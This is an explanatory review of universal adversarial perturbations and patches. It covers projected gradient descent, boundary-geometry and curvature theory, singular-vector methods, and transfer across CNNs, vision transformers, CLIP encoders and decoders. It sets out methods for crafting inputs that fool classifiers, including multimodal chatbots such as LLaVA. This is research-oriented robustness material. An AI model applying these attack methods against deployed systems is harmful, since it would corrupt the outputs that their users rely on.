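# Universal adversarial perturbations and patches: what happens to an attack that must work on many inputs at once

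## Attacks on one image, attacks on many images, and training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns photographs. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini uses the example of a tabby cat that an image-recognition network labels correctly with 88% confidence. When the pixels are shifted by amounts too small for people to notice, the same network labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

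A perturbation like that one is a *per-image perturbation*, because an attacker who wants the network to misread a different photograph has to compute a new one. A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that fools a network when an attacker adds it to almost any photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported the first of these and gave them their name. A *patch* is a related kind of pattern that can be printed. It covers a small region of the scene and may change the pixels there without limit.

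A universal perturbation, like a per-image perturbation, changes the input and leaves the network alone. It is also one set of numbers that has to work for a whole dataset, like the weights learned in ordinary training. This makes it convenient for studying what happens to an exploit that must work on many inputs at once.

### One procedure, three problems

An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers, x, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It combines these with a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ, by multiplying and adding, and outputs a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the "confidence" in the guacamole example.

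The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how far the output is from a label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program takes a small random batch of labelled images, computes the gradient, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can run the same procedure but keep the weights fixed and change the image instead, which is why Carlini says that anyone who can train a model can attack it.

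Suppose the attacker wants a particular wrong label t (guacamole, say). Then all three problems are minimisations of the same loss:

| Problem | What changes | Inputs it must work on | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image perturbation | δ, added to one image | 1 | minimise L(θ, x + δ, t) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Universal perturbation | one δ, added to every image | K | minimise (1/K) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, t) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
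| Training | the weights θ | N | minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over θ |

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is its *budget*, the largest size the attacker allows. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer maximises the loss on the true label instead. The rows differ mainly in the variable being optimised and the number of inputs it has to work on. Training also has no budget, and each training image keeps its own label.

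The K images in the second row are the *base set*, a term from *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021). When K = 1, the second row is the same as the first. Park, Wei and colleagues describe universality as the constraint that δ may not depend on the input. The phrase *shared constraint* comes from this description and refers to any requirement that one solution work on many inputs, views or models.

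The attack and the training can run in one loop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) nested the first problem inside the third. For each training image, their method finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Formally, it minimises over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ within budget. This is called adversarial training, and it produces an *adversarially trained network*. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such a network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a strong attack.

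*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) does the same with a universal δ. For each batch of images, the program moves the weights one step down the loss, then moves δ one step up the same loss. The updates to both accumulate over the whole run.

Any δ that works on all K images works on each of them, so at equal budget the best universal perturbation can never beat the best per-image perturbations on the same images. Shafahi and colleagues call the universal attack "a more constrained version of the per-instance attack" and conclude that a network that withstands every per-image perturbation of a given size must also withstand every universal one of that size. Experiments are needed to find out how much, and in what respect, using one perturbation for all the images hurts the attacker.

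### Budgets, and why papers' numbers do not match

Without a limit on δ, an attacker could paste in a photograph of guacamole. Researchers mostly set the limit with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, max |δⱼ|. A limit of 8 on the usual 0–255 colour scale lets every value change by up to 8 steps at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, √(Σ δⱼ²). It limits the total change, which the attacker can spread evenly or concentrate in one part of the image.

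The ℓ∞ constraint is still in use. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a universal image perturbation against models that handle images and text together, and separately limits how many words the attack can substitute in the text.

Some papers measure colour values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, and not all specify which, so their budgets can be hard to compare. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 on images with an average ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an average largest value of about 250, which indicates a 0–255 scale. On a 0–1 scale, that budget is about 7.8, or 1.3 times the 6.0 used by Park and colleagues, although the unconverted figure is more than 300 times as large. The ℓ∞ budgets in the two papers are closer still, at 10/255 and 8/255.

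Mądry and colleagues use two pixel scales in one paper. Their budget is 0.3 on a 0–1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on a 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. On the 0–255 scale, the MNIST budget is 76.5, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. This is more reasonable than it seems, because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and a person can read the digits through a good deal of grey.

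ℓ2 budgets have a further catch, because the norm grows with the number of pixels. Park and colleagues allowed 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 on larger photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and an ImageNet picture, at the customary 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528. Spread evenly, the two budgets move each value by about 4.6 and 3.9 steps out of 255. The "six times larger" budget is slightly the tighter one per pixel.

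### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to solve the first two problems is projected gradient descent, PGD for short. For one image and a target label t it goes like this:

1. Start with a random δ inside the budget, or with zero.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, t) with respect to δ. This gives a slope for every colour value in the picture.
3. Take a short step that lowers the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget the usual step moves every value by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
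4. If δ now exceeds the budget, move it to the nearest point that does not. For ℓ∞ that means cutting each value off at −ε and ε; for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole of δ until its length is ε.
5. Go back to step 2.

In one line, the update is δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇L)), where Π stands for step 4. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 when training on CIFAR-10, and 20 steps for their hardest test. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. So when a per-image attack fails, the cause is probably not just an unlucky starting point.

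PGD's predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*), takes a single full-size step. The example in PyTorch's tutorial uses it to make a classifier label a panda a "gibbon". The paper explains why such a small change has such a large effect by considering a model that only computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in whichever direction helps the attack changes the sum by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is still ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n, which is large for photographs.

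For a universal perturbation, only step 2 changes. The program draws a batch from the base set, averages the gradients over it, updates the single δ, and carries it over to the next batch. Park and colleagues used 10 steps for each per-image perturbation and up to 100 passes over the base set, in batches of 128 or 256, for each universal one. As in training, the test that matters is on images outside the base set.

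Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker can in principle maximise the mean loss by making the network extremely wrong about a single image and leaving the others alone. Shafahi and colleagues dealt with this by capping each image's loss at a fixed value, beyond which further errors on that image don't raise the mean.

The choice of optimiser also matters a lot. On a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 95.2% of clean images correctly, plain gradient steps with a budget of 8 produced a universal perturbation that reduced accuracy to 42.6%. With the same budget, PGD and two other common variants reduced it to between 13% and 14%. A universal attack that looks mild may therefore just be badly optimised, which matters when comparing universal attacks with single-image ones.

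### Counting successes

Two common scores are easy to mix up. The *fooling rate* is the share of images whose predicted label changes to any other label when the perturbation is added. The *targeted success rate* is the share that end up with the label the attacker chose. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines both, under the names fooling ratio and targeted fooling ratio.

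A high targeted success rate is usually much harder to achieve than a high fooling rate, which counts any changed prediction. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, for example, and a perturbation that only makes the network confuse one terrier with another still raises the fooling rate. Neither score is the same as lost accuracy. An image counts as fooled even if the perturbation changes a wrong prediction to the right one. With ten equally common classes, a perturbation that has no effect still gets a targeted success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

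### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbations often consist of real information, rather than noise that happens to hit a flaw in a particular network.

Their definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero by some margin ρ. It is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] is also above zero, where an adversary chooses the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. An example would be a faint, fine-grained texture that is slightly more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. It is a good clue on clean photographs, but a small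 perturbation can erase or reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label t at random for each training image. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as t, then labelled the perturbed image t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" and frogs labelled "truck". They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

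Networks trained on the mislabelled pictures got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained on the original data. Only the perturbations in the mislabelled pictures reliably matched the new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also predict the label in untouched photographs.

A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly towards the new label, and a network might learn from that shift. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that this effect could account for a small amount of accuracy. The second version of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues addresses the problem better. They replaced the random labels with a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for instance, were given the same wrong label. Everything a person can see in the pictures then pointed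 consistently to a wrong answer, and a network that relied on it would fail the test badly. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

Non-robust features exist and attacks use them, but Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all attacks do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with similar results, then looked for attacks that don't use these features. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation computed on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, it had presumably altered something in the data that all five networks use. If not, they called it an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one set of weights. A sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs at the smallest budgets, while most used non-robust features at larger ones.

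The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations designed not to carry over to the copies, then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images. Only 3.9% of the images kept the target label, compared with 95.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on why networks are vulnerable. They propose that networks pack more features into their internal representation than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another and an attacker can exploit the interference. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this to the older account based on non-robust features. In a toy model with 100 planted features, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 that Elimadi had designated as non-robust. But Elimadi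 defined non-robust features as those thirty times fainter than the rest, and the model reconstructed its input rather than classifying it, so the result is suggestive at most.

### What a milder exploit would be

Attacks on single images reach extreme errors with changes nobody can see. Does an exploit become less extreme when it has to work on many images? "Extreme" can mean at least four things here:

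- **Small size.** Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet an ℓ∞ change of 2 out of 255 is often enough to do serious damage to an ordinary network one image at a time, while earlier universal perturbations used 10.
- **High success.** Per-image attacks took Park and colleagues' network, which sorts ImageNet pictures into ten broad groups, from 95.7% accuracy to below 1%.
- **High confidence.** The guacamole answer came with more confidence than the correct one.
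- **Meaninglessness to people.** Even magnified, a per-image perturbation towards "bird" does not look like a bird or like anything else.

An attack is milder if it needs a larger perturbation, fails more often, leaves the network less confident in its wrong answer, or makes a change that a person can understand. An attack can be milder in one of these ways without being milder in the others. An attacker can nearly always succeed more often by using a larger perturbation, so a fair comparison has to hold either size or success rate fixed. Confidence need not rise with success rate. With the same limit on perturbation size on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a simple classifier on 99.9% of images at an average confidence of 79.3%, and a deeper network on only 89.4% of images but at an average confidence of 97.6%. Meaninglessness is the hardest of the four to judge, because a non-robust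 feature means nothing to a person but is still real evidence about the label.

In one simple case, a perturbation shared by thousands of images is as strong as one made for a single image and just as hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Adding δ to an image shifts a linear model's score by the same amount whatever the image is, so the best perturbation for one 3 is the best for every 3, and its negative is the best for every 7. These two perturbations raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and people could not readily see anything in them related to 3s or 7s.

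Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients change from image to image. The smallest change that fools a network on a given image moves it directly toward the nearest part of the *decision boundary*, the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted label changes. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that a universal perturbation has to move nearly every image across the boundary with the same change. This is possible only if the boundary is similar in some way near different images.

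## The case that decision boundaries share directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that one small vector changes the label of most photographs, and they concluded that the decision boundaries near different photographs face in partly similar directions. If the directions were unrelated, a vector that changes the label of one photograph would do no more to the next than random noise does.

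### One vector from many small steps

Their algorithm takes a base set and begins with v = 0, which is no perturbation at all. It goes through the images one by one:

1. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, leave v alone and move on.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra step Δv that takes the image, with v already added, across the boundary.
3. Replace v by v + Δv.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, move it to the nearest vector that does not.
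5. After the last image, count how many images v fools. If the share is below the target, go through the set again.

In step 2, the 2016 algorithm runs a small attack on each image using DeepFool, an earlier method that treats the boundary as flat, steps straight towards it, and repeats until the label changes. Unlike PGD with averaged gradients, the 2016 algorithm never computes a loss over a whole batch. A step that fools the fortieth image can undo the success on the third, and only repeated passes over the images correct this.

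They computed perturbations for six convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small learned filters. They used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class. The table gives fooling rates on 50,000 other images, and the last column shows how often each network's ℓ∞ perturbation fooled the other five.

| Network | ℓ2 size 2,000 | ℓ∞ size 10 | Same ℓ∞ perturbation on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
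| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Fooling rates on the base set were at most 2.4 points higher than on new images, so the perturbations hardly overfit. Even a base set of 500 images, one for every two ImageNet classes, gave a perturbation that fooled more than 30% of new images on GoogLeNet. The directions it exploits must therefore be common to classes absent from the base set.

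Better optimisers have since raised these numbers considerably. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the best attack fools VGG-19 on 96.4% of images and GoogLeNet on 90.5%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares algorithms on AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, using only 500 images. The 2016 algorithm fools the network 48.7% of the time, and the new one 96.1%. Much of the gap between universal and per-image success rates in the early work therefore came from the early algorithm.

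An attacker doesn't even need real photographs. Zhang and colleagues list a method that uses no ImageNet data and still fools four of the five networks in their comparison on 87% to 91% of images, and ResNet-152 on 65%. These perturbations also transfer to other networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports that one computed on AlexNet fools AlexNet on 96.7% of images, VGG-16 on 72.3% and ResNet-152 on 43.6%. We would expect these results if the shared directions are a property of the network and images are only a way to find them.

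### Between noise and a single-image attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their CaffeNet perturbation with random noise to show that an ℓ2 length of 2,000 is small. At that length, the universal perturbation fools the network on 85% of images and a random vector on 10%. They also tried a per-image perturbation taken from one random image, the sum of the per-image perturbations over the base set, and the average ImageNet picture. All of these did far worse at similar lengths. The sum's poor result means that adding up per-image perturbations does not produce a good universal one.

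Random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on a typical image, and we can use this length to estimate the size of the smallest per-image perturbation. Let r be the length of that perturbation, which is the distance from the image to the boundary, and let d be the number of colour values. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, so a vector of length s typically has a component of only s/√d along that direction. Noise therefore reaches the boundary when s is roughly r√d. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so r is about 20,000/388, or roughly 50.

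The average picture has a length of 50,000. The per-image perturbation is about 0.1% of that length, the universal one 4%, and the noise 40%. The universal perturbation, which works on most images, is about 40 times as large as the per-image one and a tenth as large as the noise, so in ratio terms it is closer to the noise.

The factor of 40 is rough because the formula holds only up to a constant, and the universal perturbation fools 85% of images while a per-image attack fools practically all. But a better search might find a smaller universal vector that works as well, since the algorithm used a budget fixed in advance at 2,000 and stopped when enough images changed label.

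By the same arithmetic, the boundaries need to have little in common. Suppose every image lies a distance of 50 from a flat piece of boundary. A vector of length 2,000 crosses that piece if its component along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, is at least 50, or one fortieth of its length. The vector can therefore be at 88.6° to the normal, whereas an unrelated vector would be at almost exactly 90°. The boundaries "face similar ways" only in this weak sense, since the vector needs just a slight tilt towards the boundary for most images.

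### The evidence in the boundary normals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested directly whether decision boundaries near different images share directions. The smallest perturbation that fools the network on an image is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the boundary's normal at that point. They computed this perturbation for many validation images on CaffeNet, rescaled each normal to length 1, and used the normals as the columns of a matrix N.

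The singular values of N measure how its columns spread over different directions. If all normals were parallel, as they are for a linear classifier with two classes, only one singular value would differ from zero. Randomly oriented normals would make the values decline slowly, but on CaffeNet the values fell quickly, much faster than those for random vectors of the same length. Most normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the image space.

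They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute N. It fooled nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for ordinary noise. They wrote that universal perturbations are "partly due" to this subspace, and that caution is justified because 38% is well below the 85% fooled by the universal perturbation.

Some of that gap arises because a random vector is as likely to push an image away from its boundary as towards it. If the image has one flat piece of boundary nearby, this limits the fooling rate to about half. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along any one normal in that subspace. If every normal lay in the subspace and every image were 50 from its boundary, about 40% of images would cross. These assumptions are too simple for the agreement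 with 38% to count as proof, but the estimate explains why a random vector in the right subspace does worse than the algorithm's, which is chosen to work on most images at once.

### Curvature

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved one theorem for flat decision boundaries and another for curved ones, and argued that only the curved case accounts for deep networks.

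In the flat case, if the normals all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, there is a vector v of length at most r√(em)/δ (with e ≈ 2.718) such that adding or subtracting v fools the classifier on all but a fraction δ of the images. This bound grows with √m, whereas the length of noise required to fool the classifier grows with √d, so a small perturbation is enough when m is small.

For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999. With δ = 0.15, the bound is about 347 times the per-image size, compared with about 388 times for noise and about 40 times for the perturbation on CaffeNet. In deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, which raises the bound further. The theorem also allows +v for some images and −v for others, but a real universal perturbation must be the same for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that correlated normals explain only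 part of the weakness.

In the curved case, the decision boundary bends around the image like the inside of a bowl. Moving an image parallel to a flat boundary never brings it to the boundary, but moving it sideways inside the bowl soon does, in either direction. A perturbation along a shared sideways direction can therefore have either sign, and the direction need not match the normal to the boundary near any of the images.

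The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, near almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least κ along all but a share β of the directions. There is then a single vector that fools at least 1 − δ − β of the images, with length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ,

again in units of r. Take κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.15, purely as an illustration. The bound is then about 33, which is near the factor of 40 on CaffeNet. Stronger curvature or a larger subspace lowers it.

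The theorem requires the bowl shape to hold out to the full length of the perturbation, which in this illustration is 33 times the distance to the boundary. This is a demanding condition, because a second-order approximation is normally trustworthy only near the point where it is made. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption is more "global" than the usual notion of curvature, and checked it by drawing cross-sections of real boundaries.

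On two networks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, perturbations from the 2016 algorithm lay along directions in which the decision boundary is strongly curved, although the algorithm makes no explicit use of curvature. Such directions are rare, since cross-sections of the boundary along random directions were almost flat. A boundary can be nearly flat in most directions and sharply bent in a few, which may reconcile this theory with the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed per-image attacks to networks being too linear.

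The most direct test used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the matrices that describe the boundary's curvature for 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest positive values. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that noise would need. The 2016 algorithm does about as well but needs at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary normals did worse. The 85% rate is hard to reconcile with flat boundaries, because a random vector is as likely to point away from a flat boundary as toward it.

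A subspace of usable directions also explains why there are so many different universal perturbations. Going through the same base set in a different order gives a new perturbation almost at right angles to the last, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1. This may be why fine-tuning a network on a handful of them helped so little.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) repeated and extended the analysis and found that the positively curved directions and the limits they place on the distance to the boundary are largely common across images. The existence of universal perturbations follows from this geometry, and the higher the curvature, the smaller they can be. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper also concluded that the directions that make a network vulnerable are closely linked to those it uses to predict, so making the network more robust makes it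 less accurate. The curvature theory assumes that the shared curved directions exist and derives how small the perturbation can be, but it does not explain why training produces them.

### Finding the directions in a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without using labels or decision boundaries. They looked for a single pattern that disturbs a hidden layer of the network, a stage between the picture and the answer, as much as possible across many images.

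For a small perturbation δ, the layer's output changes by approximately J(x)δ. The Jacobian J(x) lists how fast each number in the layer changes with each colour value of the image x. Khrulkov and Oseledets fixed the ℓ∞ size of δ and maximised the sum of ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖^q over a batch of images, where ‖·‖ is the ℓq norm. They used q = 10, which gives most weight to the numbers that change most. Maximising this sum is the same as stacking the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix and finding the direction that it stretches most, called a generalised singular vector.

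The full matrix for 64 images on VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes to store. The power method avoids storing it because it needs only products of the matrix and its transpose with vectors. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales the result, and repeats. Each round brings the vector closer to the direction that the matrix stretches most, and about 60 rounds were enough. For a single image, with the loss as the layer's only output, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

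Perturbations computed from 64 images, with an ℓ∞ size of 10, fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images the rate on VGG-19 was 56%, and adding more images hardly raised it. The 2016 algorithm reached roughly 20% with 128 images and, according to the curve in its paper, needs about 3,000 to reach 60%.

The strongest evidence here for shared directions is how few images the attack needs. If each image had its own sensitive directions, the best compromise for 16 images would be useless on the other 50,000. However, the rate levels off at about 63%, well below what the 2016 algorithm achieves with enough data. The linear approximation probably sets this limit, since it describes how the layer responds to very small changes and ignores all later layers.

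Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested a reason for the sharing. Early layers gave the best perturbations, and these looked like dense patterns of edges. All image networks learn to detect edges first, so a pattern that strongly activates the edge detectors would disrupt any network on any picture. In line with this, the VGG-19 perturbation worked better than the networks' own perturbations on VGG-16 (60% against 52%) and ResNet-50 (47% against 44%). The VGG-16 comparison is cleaner because both perturbations came from the same layer of their networks, while ResNet-50's own came from a different layer, its first convolution.

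They also reported the networks' confidence, which fooling rates leave out. ResNet-50 labelled one picture mashed potato with 94.2% confidence before the attack and a stole, a kind of scarf, with 21.7% after it. On the same picture, VGG-19 went from 68.3% confidence in its original label to 26.5% in flatworm. Confidence in the new label was low in most cases, but on another picture VGG-16 went from 55.0% for fountain to 61.4% for carousel. These are only four pictures, and the attack did not aim at confident errors. Still, the networks were much less confident in these errors than in the guacamole example, where confidence was 99%.

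*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) still uses the method's objective and adds a limit on how many pixels may change.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks that were current in 2017. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut a picture into square tiles and learn which tiles to compare. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes universality as a fundamental property of adversarial examples "rather than an artifact of specific architectures". Universal perturbations also exist for the newer networks, but how well they work depends on the network and how it was trained.

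In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-free evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and combines and mutates the better ones. After 64 generations, accuracy had fallen from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The transformer lost about half as many points as ResNet-50, but evolutionary search is a crude optimiser in so many dimensions, so a stronger attack could well reduce accuracy further.

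Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found no general advantage for transformers among networks that learn from unlabelled pictures. Under universal perturbations, a large transformer trained with a method called DINO lost 38% of its accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained the same way lost 44%. But with another method, MoCoV3, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50 lost 64%, while the ResNet-50 lost 36%.

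Their most interesting result for the geometric view comes from eight versions of ResNet-50, seven self-supervised and one trained with labels. They measured how vulnerable each version was to attack on ImageNet, retrained all of its weights for other tasks, and measured again. The rankings of the networks before and after retraining had a correlation of 0.88 for universal perturbations, but only 0.12 for per-image attacks. So the weakness that a universal perturbation exploits seems to survive a change of task, while the weaknesses specific to single images seem to change. Eight networks are few for a correlation, but this is what we would expect if universal perturbations use broad features of a network's geometry and per-image ones use local detail.

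The largest test of transfer involves CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned pictures from the web. A CLIP image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching pictures and captions more similar. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the possible labels, so it can sort pictures into classes that nobody specified during training.

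Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one perturbation δ that works on many such encoders. Their program lowers the similarity between a picture's embeddings with and without δ, averaged over a batch and several encoders. Like the singular-vector method, this disturbs a representation and ignores labels. At each step the program picks a few encoders from a pool, mainly those that the current δ fools least, with a bonus for those the program has seldom tried. The ℓ∞ limit on δ is 12 out of 255.

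The perturbation was tested on nine encoders outside the pool. The score is the share of the original accuracy lost, so it is not directly comparable with a fooling rate.

| Encoders in the pool | ImageNet | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

As the pool grew, the perturbation had to work on more networks, and this made it more effective on networks outside the pool. A single encoder evidently has many directions an attacker could use, but only some of them work on other encoders. A larger pool helps to find those. On ImageNet, the gain had nearly stopped by 64 encoders, when more than a third of the accuracy remained. Replacing ImageNet with other image sets made little difference to transfer, so the encoders mattered more than the images.

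Huang and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on transformers carried over to convolutional encoders, while those computed on convolutional encoders did poorly on transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several recent studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limited effect on transformers. If added edges overwhelmed all networks in the same way, as Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed, the direction of transfer would not matter.

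The same perturbations also disrupt chatbots that accept pictures, because many contain a CLIP encoder. With the pool of 64, picture descriptions by OpenFlamingo lost 53.3% of their quality score and those by LLaVA lost 29.6%. Both systems contain the same image encoder, so much of the effect depends on what the rest of the system does with the disturbed embedding. *LAMP* (2026) presents a universal perturbation that is stronger on Mantis-CLIP, a model that can compare several pictures. It succeeds on 72.6% of a description task, while X-Transfer succeeds on 23.2%.

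Other recent work also finds that attacks transfer between networks, but unevenly. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests universal patches for infrared pictures on four CLIP-type encoders. Patches made on OpenAI's CLIP succeed 94% to 100% of the time on that encoder, but average only 31% to 51% on others. Patches made on MetaCLIP average 13% to 28% on other encoders. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* notes that transfer is still limited when the budget is small.

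A universal perturbation requires only that the decision boundaries within one network share directions, and the newer results support Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on that point. In 2017 they also compared different networks, and found that the most curved directions of two small CIFAR-10 networks overlapped and that directions computed on CaffeNet were mostly curved on VGG-16 too. The results for CLIP and transformers suggest that this overlap between networks is partial and shrinks when the architectures differ.

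### Error-correcting decoders

The geometric argument doesn't assume the inputs are images, so it should apply to networks that process other signals. Lei, Jalali and colleagues tested it on radio messages in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026). A transmitter adds check bits to a message, noise corrupts the signal on the way, and a decoder works out what the transmitter sent. Engineers have long used hand-designed decoders, but transformers trained for the job now make fewer errors.

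Lei and colleagues compared random, universal and per-input perturbations of equal length, which work on images often doesn't do. The table shows how often the transformer CrossMPT failed on a code that turns 24 bits into 49, at the lowest noise level they tried.

| Perturbation | Decoding failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, by gradient ascent | 1 in 640 |
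| Universal, top principal component | 1 in 340 |
| Per-input, one gradient step | 1 in 170 |
| Per-input, PGD | 1 in 26 |

The universal perturbations again fall between noise and the per-input attacks. At equal length, the better one causes about 29 times as many failures as noise does, and PGD on single inputs causes 13 times as many as that universal perturbation.

These perturbations may have been larger than reported. Lei and colleagues give their length as one thousandth of the received signal's, but by their formula the ordinary channel noise in this test is about half as long as the transmitted signal. A random addition several hundred times shorter than the noise should make no measurable difference, yet failures rose fivefold. All the perturbations had the same limit, so the order in the table should hold even if that limit was larger than stated.

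The principal-component attack by Lei and colleagues computes the gradient q of the loss for each of N received signals. It then takes the direction δ that maximises the average of (δ · q)², which is the top eigenvector of the matrix (1/N) Σ qqᵀ. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used nearly the same calculation on boundary normals to explain universal perturbations. Lei and colleagues use it to construct one, and in every setting they tabulated, their attack did more harm than gradient ascent.

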